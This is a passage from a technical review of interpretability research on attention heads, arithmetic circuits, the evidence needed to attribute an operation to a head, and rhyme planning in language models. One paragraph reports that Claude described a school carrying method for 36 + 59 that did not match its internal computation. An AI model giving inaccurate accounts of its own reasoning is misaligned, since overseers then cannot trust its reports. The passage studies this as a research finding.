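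Nikankin and colleagues then found that about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, roughly 1.5%, were enough for most of the performance. Many of these neurons implement simple rules, or heuristics. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this makes the correct answer, 158, more likely, but also many wrong ones. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to results with a certain remainder. The model reaches the right answer because many rules each raise its logit a little, a mechanism they call a "bag of heuristics".

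An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons in Llama-3 8B to at least one rule. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems their rule covers, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons for several rules that apply to the same problem did much more damage than removing as many neurons with unrelated rules. The rules therefore predict which problems a neuron matters for. But the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and a neuron could count as following a rule even if the overlap was little more than 60%.

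The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. A shortage of rules therefore doesn't explain the model's mistakes.

### Whether both accounts can be right

In both accounts, attention heads mainly move the numbers, but the accounts differ on what the MLP layers do. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one method that turns two helices into a third, whereas Nikankin and colleagues describe many separate rules and no overall algorithm.

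Much of this could be the same mechanism described at two levels of detail. A neuron that reads the circle for last digits and is active at one angle will look like a rule for "results ending in 5", and one that reads a broad stretch of the circle with T = 100 will look like a rule for a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark's analysis of neurons supports this. They described the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons as sums of waves in a, b and a + b, and these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

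The accounts still conflict over whether the rules form a system. If the neurons together carry out a rotation, the same procedure should work for every pair of numbers, whereas a loose collection of rules could fail on some sums simply because it covers them weakly. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of these sums wrong, which seems to favour the loose collection, although a noisy rotation would also make mistakes. Most plausibly, heads deliver the numbers as helices and neurons respond to patterns in them, but whether the neurons' combined effect amounts to the angle method is still open.

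### Separate circuits for separate digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found some of the missing organisation by looking for MLP neurons sensitive to particular columns of a three-digit sum. Llama-3 represents a number like 347 as one token, so the input doesn't force it to work digit by digit.

Their main test was activation patching on groups of neurons. While the model calculated 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of its neurons for the units digit with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama-3 8B, such interventions produced exactly the predicted change in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama-3 70B, between 15% and 33.5%. The effect is specific, but the circuits are not small, since on average about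 60% of the neurons in each MLP layer studied in the 8B model belonged to at least one of them.

These sums involved no carrying, so each digit of the answer depended on only one column. In a further experiment, Baeumel and colleagues took the units neurons' values from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. When they patched these values into 347 + 231, the answer mostly shifted from 578 towards 572 rather than 582. The last digit changed without the carry, so another part of the model probably handles carrying.

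Baeumel and colleagues also found neurons that follow the kind of rules Nikankin and colleagues described. A neuron for even results belonged to the units circuit, and one for results between 900 and 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. The researchers suggest that many heuristic neurons are parts of digit circuits. They inspected only a small number of neurons by eye, but if they are right, the bag of heuristics would have some internal order.

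### Two layers are enough to collect the numbers

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, measured how little communication between tokens addition needs. They studied prompts of the form A + B + C = in Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers. A natural guess is that the model calculates A + B at the position of B and adds C later. To test this, they restricted the model in three ways:

1. For the first 15 layers, they gave each token an average of its vectors across many similar problems. This preserved its identity and the type of task, but no information about the other numbers in this problem.
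2. In the next two layers, only the last token could read from the others.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token had to finish the calculation alone.

In the second and third stages, tokens could still attend to the marker at the start of the text, because blocking that disrupts the model. The restricted model solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. The model can therefore do the whole calculation after the numbers reach the last token, without working out A + B at an earlier one.

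Very few heads carried the numbers to the last token. The two transfer layers have 64 heads, and accuracy was still 95.5% with 59 of them removed. Three of the remaining five attend to one number each: L16H21 to A, L15H13 to B and L15H3 to C. The restricted model could be an artificial shortcut, so Mamidanna and colleagues also tested the full model. When they stopped its last token from attending to the others in layer 15, accuracy dropped on every arithmetic task. Doing the same in layer 16 lowered accuracy on most of them. Baeumel and colleagues also found that the numbers reach the last position in these two layers.

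The result depends on the prompt and the model. The restricted model answered "The sum of A and B is" as well as the full one, but it solved only 0.5% of short word problems about cookies and 0.1% of additions written in Python. These tasks evidently need more exchange between tokens, perhaps to work out what to add. Pythia and GPT-J needed seven or eight transfer layers and even then kept only about 62% to 65% of their correct answers for A + B.

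### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used attribution graphs to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. They describe two parallel paths for 36 + 59. As Baeumel and colleagues summarise it, one estimates the rough size of the result and the other generates its last digit. The second path needs only the 6 and the 9, whose sum ends in 5. If the first path narrows the result to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

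With this method, the model doesn't need to carry a 1 as a separate step, because the size estimate already reflects it. That might also be why the units circuit in Llama-3 didn't pass on a carry, though nobody has shown that the two models work alike.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. This doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model. Claude was trained on many human explanations of addition and can repeat one without access to its own calculation. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence of the mechanism, even when the answer is right and the description sounds plausible.

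Since attribution graphs take the attention weights as given, they don't show why the heads fetched these numbers.

### Whether arithmetic shares its circuits with language

If a few heads fetch numbers for addition, they might do similar work in ordinary sentences. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they estimated how much every connection between heads and MLP layers mattered and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit. They then measured how many connections pairs of circuits shared and tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another.

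Circuits were similar when the task was the same, even if the wording differed. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" resembled the one for calculating "two times one plus three", but not the one for spelling out the expression in words. Circuits for calculation had little in common with those for grammar, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Finding the part of an expression to calculate first and finding the head word of a phrase both require working out a structure, but their circuits couldn't replace each other.

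The model's circuit for finding what to calculate first did poorly at the calculation itself. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may not work through an expression step by step as people do. This fits the finding that Llama-3 can collect all three numbers before it starts to add, but is only indirect evidence.

They caution that two circuits with few shared connections may still depend on each other, because those few can matter a lot. In Llama-3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression could also do a fair amount of arithmetic. The separation became clearer when each circuit contained only as many connections as its task needed. So arithmetic and grammar mostly use different connections in these models, but they may still share some important heads.

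### Arithmetic that these studies leave unexplained

The studies of pretrained models mostly use small whole numbers and answers that fit into one token. Nikankin and colleagues give circuits for multiplication and division within those limits. None of these studies explains long multiplication or long division, where the answer takes several tokens and depends on intermediate results, or gives a circuit for calculations with negative or fractional answers.

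How Llama-3 carries is also unexplained. The evidence shows only that its units circuit doesn't contain the carry, although Quirke and Barez explain carrying in a network trained only to add. Models such as Qwen and Gemma, which split numbers into single digits, also need a way to put the digits together. In Gemma-2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues found a large circuit for the digit the model was about to write and a smaller one for the next digit, but they didn't trace how the model combines them.

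Word problems and arithmetic in code need parts that the two-layer transfer circuit lacks, and none of these studies identified them. The studies of pretrained models all looked at answers given without written working. When a model writes out its steps, each result becomes part of the text, so heads can fetch it later. That could make heads much more important to the calculation, but finding out would take a separate analysis.

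## What it takes to show that a head implements an operation

The claim that an attention head copies names, or fetches a number for a sum, can mean four different things. The head's activity may fit the operation. The model may need the head to perform it. The head may be enough for the operation together with a few other components. Or the operation may be all that the head does. Researchers sometimes slide from one of these claims to another, but each needs its own test:

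| Claim | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Its activity fits the operation | Attention patterns, probes, the tokens its output favours | Whether later components use the output |
| It is necessary | Ablation, noising | Whether other heads stepped in, and which information mattered |
| It is sufficient with a few others | Ablating everything outside the circuit | Whether another circuit would do as well |
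| The operation is all it does | Replacing the head with a version that does nothing else, on varied text | Functions that the tested text rarely calls for |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, relate such claims to computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Observation can show that two things are correlated, and intervention can show that changing one changes the other on average. Neither establishes what would have happened on a particular prompt under an untested intervention. By this standard, ablating a circuit shows that it affects the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour comes only from this circuit.

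The usual measure of sufficiency is faithfulness:

faithfulness = task score of the circuit alone / task score of the full model

The 87% for GPT-2 small's name-finding circuit is one such figure, and it depends partly on what the researchers put in place of the other components, such as averages or values from a prompt with a different answer. A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. If either of two heads can supply the answer, a circuit with only one of them gets a perfect score but leaves out half of the mechanism.

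### Heads that point to the answer but aren't needed

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, examined ten components that Llama-3 8B might use for sums of the form A + B + C =. They used 99 sums that the model always got right. To see which tokens a head's output promotes, they multiplied that output by the unembedding matrix (the logit lens). Among the late heads, L28H18 gave the strongest signal, ranking the right answer first for 22% of the sums and in the top three for 45.5%. L26H3 came second. When Khan and colleagues removed either head, accuracy stayed at 1.000.

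Both heads attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text and little to the numbers. The answer is already in the residual stream by layer 26, so these heads may just be repeating it. The model doesn't need them to get these sums right, but they could still contribute something that accuracy doesn't measure. If the correct token's logit is well above the others, a head can increase it further without changing the model's answer.

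The logit lens can also miss a component that matters. The output of the MLP in layer 20 had the right answer among its top five tokens for only 5% of the sums, but zeroing that output lowered accuracy to 73.7%. This MLP seems to prepare information that later layers turn into the answer.

The evidence for L16H21, which fetches the first number, A, is much better. The head puts 98% of its attention on A, and zeroing its output lowered accuracy to 19.2%. Blocking only its attention to A lowered accuracy to 10.1%, while blocking its attention to B or C had no effect. When Khan and colleagues patched in the head's output from a sum with a different first number, the model gave the answer to that other sum 98% of the time. The patching result shows what information the head carries, which ablation alone couldn't do.

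Khan and colleagues built this test for AI agents that explain circuits. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten components correctly. One based on Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that only correlated with the answer for a cause.

### Heads that others replace

Ablation can also make an important head look useless. In the same addition circuit, L15H3 is the main head that fetches the third number, but L15H31 and L16H1 can fetch it too. Removing L15H31 alone lowered accuracy only to 98%, but removing it after L15H3 lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 41.4%. Removing L16H1 as well lowered it to 12.1%, although removing L16H1 alone did not lower accuracy.

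*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated, an effect generally called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured it for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, so ablating a head still had a small effect. Possibly 30% of the repair came from layer normalisation. Removing a head's output changes the size of the residual stream, so layer normalisation rescales everything else in the stream by a different amount. This part of self-repair doesn't require any other head to take over the lost function.

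The effect can be large, as in the name-finding circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

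They also proved that measurements of single heads in the intact model can fail to reveal such backups. A head that does nothing until another fails can look exactly like a head that never does anything. Their method therefore measures each head twice:

growth = effect of ablating the head with the name movers gone − effect with them present

Ranking heads by growth identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

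Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything wakes up. In their account, the compensating components were already responding to the ablated one, and ablation only makes this visible. They write a component's support for the right answer as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal in the component under ablation. It is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal favours neither answer, and −1 when it comes from a matching prompt with the opposite answer. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, whose support for the answer rises steadily as the signal weakens. A backup that switched on would stay flat at first and then rise.

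Ahmad and colleagues tested this on individual neurons and on single directions in the outputs of heads and MLP layers, using four models that classified statements as true or false. Of the 81 neurons and directions that could respond, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of the response's range. In GPT-2 small's name-finding circuit, seven of ten heads fitted the formula, all as counterweights. The main evidence comes from a single task, and a gentle curve might fit about as well as a line.

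The formula also helps to explain why ablation methods disagree. If a neuron's value is a on this prompt and a′ on the matching one, setting it to v amounts to

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting it to the average, 2, gives λ = 0. Setting it to zero gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which pushes more strongly towards "false" than the false statement does. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives λ = +2, which strengthens the normal signal instead of removing it.

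Under either account, a small drop after ablating one head is weak evidence that the head is unimportant. The accounts differ on whether a description of the undisturbed model should include the compensating heads. If those heads are counterweights, the description should include them, because they affect the output even when no head is ablated.

### Heads with several roles

L10H7, the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small, looks harmful on the name task but is useful on web text. It also takes part in self-repair. McDougall and colleagues calculated that L10H7 and L11H10, the other negative name mover, account for 39% of the repair after the name movers are removed. Copy suppression explains this role too, because the prediction of "Mary" is weaker without the name movers, so there is less to suppress.

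The same operation can also help on the name task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that copy suppression heads in the Pythia models mainly lower the score of the wrong name. Researchers can therefore learn little about a head's operation from its role in one task unless they also test the head outside that task.

The reduced version of L10H7 that could only suppress kept about three-quarters of the head's effect on web text. The rest of the effect could come from another function, or the description of suppression could be flawed. A related method, causal scrubbing, tests a hypothesis about the whole model. It replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from other text, then measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* used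 this method to develop and test a more exact description of induction in a small model.

Other heads seem to perform more than one operation, or a very general one. For example, induction heads and function vector heads overlap, which made earlier ablation studies of in-context learning misleading.

### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

If a circuit explains how a model does a task, most of it should be active on every example of the task, and it should matter less for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and school science questions.

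For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used an automated method to find the 10% of components that mattered most. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the examples. Consistency is the average share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared drops in accuracy:

specificity gap = drop on task A from ablating A's circuit − average drop on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits

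They did this with two discovery methods, EAP-IG and RelP, both of which estimate the effects of patching without patching every component separately. They also repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons as the components:

| | Heads and whole MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
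| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but not very specific. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own circuit. Most circuits passed the usual test of necessity, because ablating them did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. But that test doesn't distinguish components needed specifically for addition from those needed for every task.

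The circuits found depended heavily on the method. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by an average of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

These results are weaker evidence against claims about individual heads than they might seem, because the circuits contained a disproportionate number of MLP layers. In Llama-3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Of the three shared heads, one attended mainly to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. Addition was an exception. Ablating the components in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

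### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even if a circuit is necessary and faithful, other explanations may also fit the evidence. A question is identifiable if the available evidence rules out all answers but one, or all but a group whose differences don't matter for the purpose. A model's correct outputs alone can't identify its algorithm. For example, the Clock and Pizza methods both add perfectly, so Zhong and colleagues needed other evidence to tell them apart, such as how the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers being added.

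Causal abstraction is a stricter way to compare a network with an algorithm. For example, researchers might hypothesize that Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using an internal variable for "carry the 1". The variable would be on in 27 + 64 = 91 and off in 18 + 11 = 29. Switching it off in the first sum should change the answer to 81, so researchers look for a part of the network's internal vectors that has this effect when they replace its value with the one from the second sum. If the network and the algorithm give the same output after every such swap, they count as equivalent.

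The variable needn't correspond to a single neuron, so a popular method called distributed alignment search learns which direction in the vectors to swap. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this search can find variables the network doesn't use. This can happen when one direction separates the inputs and another changes the output, even if the two are unrelated in the network.

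A simplified example shows how this works. Let the first coordinate of a vector record whether there is a carry, without any later component using it, and let the second shift the answer by ten. Take (1, 0) for the sum with a carry and (−1, 0) for the one without. The search picks the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping the part of the vector that lies along u gives

(1, 0) + (−√2) u = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

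The two sums had the same second coordinate, but the swap changed it from 0 to −1, so the answer drops by ten. The swap created a connection that the network doesn't have.

Sutter and colleagues first found a direction in Pythia-1B that made the model appear to follow a rule no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They then found a direction for the carry in Llama-3.1 8B. Swapping values along it changed the tens digit as predicted, but when they deleted the two-dimensional plane containing it, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left accuracy at 99.1%. They acknowledge that self-repair might hide some of the damage, but the geometry is also consistent with the swap producing its effect artificially. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal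 of the plane, while the output changed along the other.

The usual method, which only rotates the vectors, had failed to find the carry, so the search needed slightly more freedom. Earlier work had shown that with arbitrary nonlinear maps, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues then proved that rotations can produce the same error under stricter conditions. Patching a head's whole output is much less prone to this error, because the researcher doesn't fit a map that could combine unrelated directions.

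### What carries over between models

One reply to these doubts is that the same explanation also holds in other models. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits that perform four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

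Individual heads changed their functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, L4H6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after 30 billion. L5H9 lost its ability to promote the next item in a series just as L11H0 gained it. But the method for finding the right name stayed much the same. At each point, the name movers and copy suppression heads explained more than 70% of performance by a path-patching measure, and the earlier steps generally explained more than half. Larger models used a similar method, with small differences such as additional duplicate-token heads. So findings about the algorithm may generalise better than findings about which heads implement it. But all of these models come from one family, and harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

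Better controls also help. Gong and colleagues asked whether removing any three heads would have revealed the same backups. They drew 5,000 random sets and chose 16 that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With these sets, the score for finding the backups fell from 0.94 to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. This rules out that the backups respond to damage in general. Li and Subramani's comparison with other tasks' circuits is also useful because it tests for specificity, which a random set can't do.

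Findings about induction heads generalise across models better than most. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which two models can share a mechanism. The components involved can do the same thing, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in the same way, or have similar weights or internal geometry. Induction heads meet the first four criteria. Trott suggests that this is because they operate directly on tokens and help predict the next token, which every language model is trained to do. A name mover, by contrast, is defined by its role in one kind of sentence.

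Trott also compared heads that attend to the previous token, the other half of the induction circuit, in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine versions of each size trained from different random weights. The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly all the models, but their positions varied more than their timing. Trott measured only attention, so the result shows that the attention pattern recurs but doesn't show that the heads always have the same function.

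### How far the claims hold for copying, induction and arithmetic

| Claim | Copying | Induction | Fetching numbers for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity fits | Strong, including evidence from weights | Strong in models of many sizes | Strong in Llama-3 8B |
| Necessary | Strong for groups of heads, often weak for one | Strong in small models, less tested in large ones | Strong for a few heads on plain sums |
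| Sufficient with others | Good for one task in GPT-2 small | Strong in tiny models | Good for plain sums if later layers stay intact |
| All the head does | Open for most heads | Open in large models | Open outside toy networks |

Copying and induction are easier to demonstrate than arithmetic because researchers can read part of the mechanism from the weights. A test on prompts covers only those prompts, but an OV circuit that raises the logit of almost every name it receives will do so wherever the head attends to a name in the usual form. For induction, evidence from the weights covers both halves of the circuit only in small attention-only models.

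In Llama-3 8B, a few heads bring the numbers in an arithmetic problem together, but the MLP layers do most or all of the calculation. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "this head adds". Khan and colleagues tested head L16H21 only on sums, so its role in ordinary text is still unknown.

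## Planning a word in advance

Copying, induction and addition all help a model predict the next token. To end a line of verse with a rhyme, a model might also represent a word several tokens ahead and choose the words before it to fit. Researchers have looked for this kind of planning in Claude and in many open models. In one open model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, they traced part of the process to five attention heads.

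### What counts as planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later word or one of its properties, such as its sound. In backward planning, that representation influences the words leading up to the later word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires causal evidence for both stages. The representation must cause the model to output the later word and to write a context in which that word fits.

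A probe that predicts a later word doesn't establish either of these. If a model always continues a sequence as 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, even though the task requires no planning. A model can also plan forward without planning backward. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably has no effect on the choice of "is".

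Later words are often easy to decode. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound of the following word. In late layers, just before the article, a probe's top five guesses included the following word up to about 90% of the time. Information about that word is therefore available when the model chooses the article, though it may not determine the choice. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that such a signal can have several origins. The model may have computed what each option leads to, its vectors may only encode how the options are related, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer by itself.

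### Why researchers use rhyming couplets

The last word of the second line in a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so researchers know roughly where the later word will be and how it should sound, although the words just before it don't determine it. They can change the rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain" and count how many lines end in the new rhyme.

A model could improvise the second line, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could choose a rhyme early and write towards it. Both can produce a good line, so we can't tell from the text alone which the model did. The newline token between the two lines is a natural place to look for an early choice, because the model has read the first rhyme word by then but hasn't written any of the second line.

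### Candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also traced the sum 36 + 59, the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline before the second line. These rhyme features later helped promote "rabbit" as the line's last word.

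The researchers then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line no longer included a comparison with an animal, so the planned word had affected the words before it. When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model ended its line with "green" even though this didn't rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, the injected word ended the line 70% of the time. For the carrot poem, they tried the intervention at every position in turn, and it worked only at the newline.

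This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning in these poems. It doesn't show that Claude always writes this way, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some features or the model sometimes improvises. Maar and colleagues point out that the study didn't analyze the model's activity at the last word of the first line, which was important in other models. The study also didn't identify the heads that carried the plan.

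### Changing the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 versions of open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines with ten different rhyme sounds and averaged the model's vectors at one position over 85 lines for each sound. To steer a line from "-ick" to "-ain", they added this vector to the residual stream:

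v = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

They added it at a single position and then let the model write the second line. For example, after "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B normally wrote that the house stood for years, "enduring every trick". With steering, it ended the line with "enduring sun and rain" instead.

At the last word of the first line, steering worked in all the models. Most produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because changing the vector of "brick" is much like changing the word itself. A model that selects a rhyme only when one is due could use the changed vector at that point and produce the new rhyme without planning it. Steering at the newline avoids this problem, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

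To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the last word of each second line and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, they supplied the new rhyme at a similar rate. The rhyme had therefore influenced earlier words in the line, regardless of where the model stored it.

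The models seem to store mostly a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer them between two rhyming words, "night" and "light", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. This test used a single poem and steering vectors from a few others. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

They also found two heads in Gemma2 9B, L30H3 and L31H15, that connect the stored rhyme to the second line. Throughout that line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they affect the prediction only at certain points, usually near the end. Maar and colleagues replaced the outputs of these two heads with their outputs under steering, leaving the rest of the model unsteered, and measured

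share recovered = (patched − unsteered) / (steered − unsteered)

where each term is the logit difference between the steered continuation and the normal one. For the line about the brick house, this is (4.61 + 2.60) / (5.48 + 2.60), or 89%. Across four couplets it ranged from 59% to 93%. MLP layers 30 to 39 then turned the information from the heads into predictions of particular words. This resembles addition, where a few heads fetch the numbers and MLP layers produce the answer.

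### Rhyming with little preparation in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using attribution graphs like Anthropic's. On 985 first lines, the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its graphs suggest that it starts the second line with little regard for the rhyme:

1. Near the end of the second line, features that recognise this position become active.
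2. They cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line.
3. This activates features for the rhyme sound, such as "-ayed", in the second line.
4. These features stay active until the model outputs a rhyming word.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the rhyme features affect a word many tokens later.

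The words in between also changed, but they didn't lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen gave the model either its original second line or the steered one, each without its last word, and steered it towards the new rhyme in both cases. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line. If the steered line had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced the rhyme more often after that line.

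This result need not contradict Maar and colleagues, whose 23 models included Qwen-3, because the two tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second line could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and a strong rhyme signal, which could hide a weak contribution from the wording. The results are consistent if these models adapt a few words near the end of the line without building the whole line around the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found some direct support for this in the larger models. In a few couplets, features for a specific rhyme word became active a little early, such as one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night".

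### A replication that found a different position

Claude's weights aren't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment on the same model. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reports replicating the experiment's central result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem used with Gemma, the third line ended with "about" and the fourth stopped just before its last word. Suppressing features for "-out" words and injecting one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 0.457, but only at one position.

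That position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, whereas in Claude it was the newline before the line began. The difference matters because pushing a model towards "around" just before it chooses a word doesn't require any plan. Jacopin corrected the paper in July, noting that the newline has no causal effect on the rhyme in these small models. The paper also claims that one head, L21H5, carries the decision to the output. The evidence is a small change in where the head attends, measured mostly on one poem, which doesn't establish that the head carries a plan.

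*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) followed up with a more thorough test of the newline. Jacopin steered three models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters at the newline and had them write whole lines. With one set of features for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases but didn't change the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about", which starts with the injected word but keeps the original rhyme by ending in "about".

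Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote, which may favour features that act on the next token over ones that store a plan. The last experiment avoided this problem by using no features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and, at every layer, replaced the newline's vectors in one poem with those from the other. Gemma 2 2B then switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that is not statistically significant. The vectors differed between the two poems, so the newline contained some information about the rhyme word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

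### Five heads in Gemma-3-27B

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the newline between the lines of rhyming couplets in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyme word from the vector at the newline, which comes eight tokens earlier on average. In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes at positions within the second line, although those positions are closer to the rhyme. On ordinary text, probes for a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The vector at a couplet's newline therefore contains unusually specific information about a later word.

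In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy between the newline and the first token of the second line grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap wasn't clearly different from zero. So the information becomes easier to read in larger models, but this could just be because the newline attends to the rhyme word and picks up its sound.

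Ma and Rui used activation patching to test whether the models use the information. They wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines differ only in the last word, for example "fright" and "fear". They replaced the vector at one position and layer with the corresponding vector from the other prompt, had the model write the second line 20 times per pair, and counted how many of these lines rhymed with the other prompt's word.

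In early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, but patching the newline didn't. This reversed around layer 30 of 62. Patching the newline worked best at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the other rhyme, and patching the last word had lost most of its effect by then. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. In the other 13 models, patching the newline did almost nothing at any layer, and patching it at all layers at once changed the rhyme in at most 7% of lines, compared with 67% in Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had strong probe results at the newline, but both kept relying on the last word.

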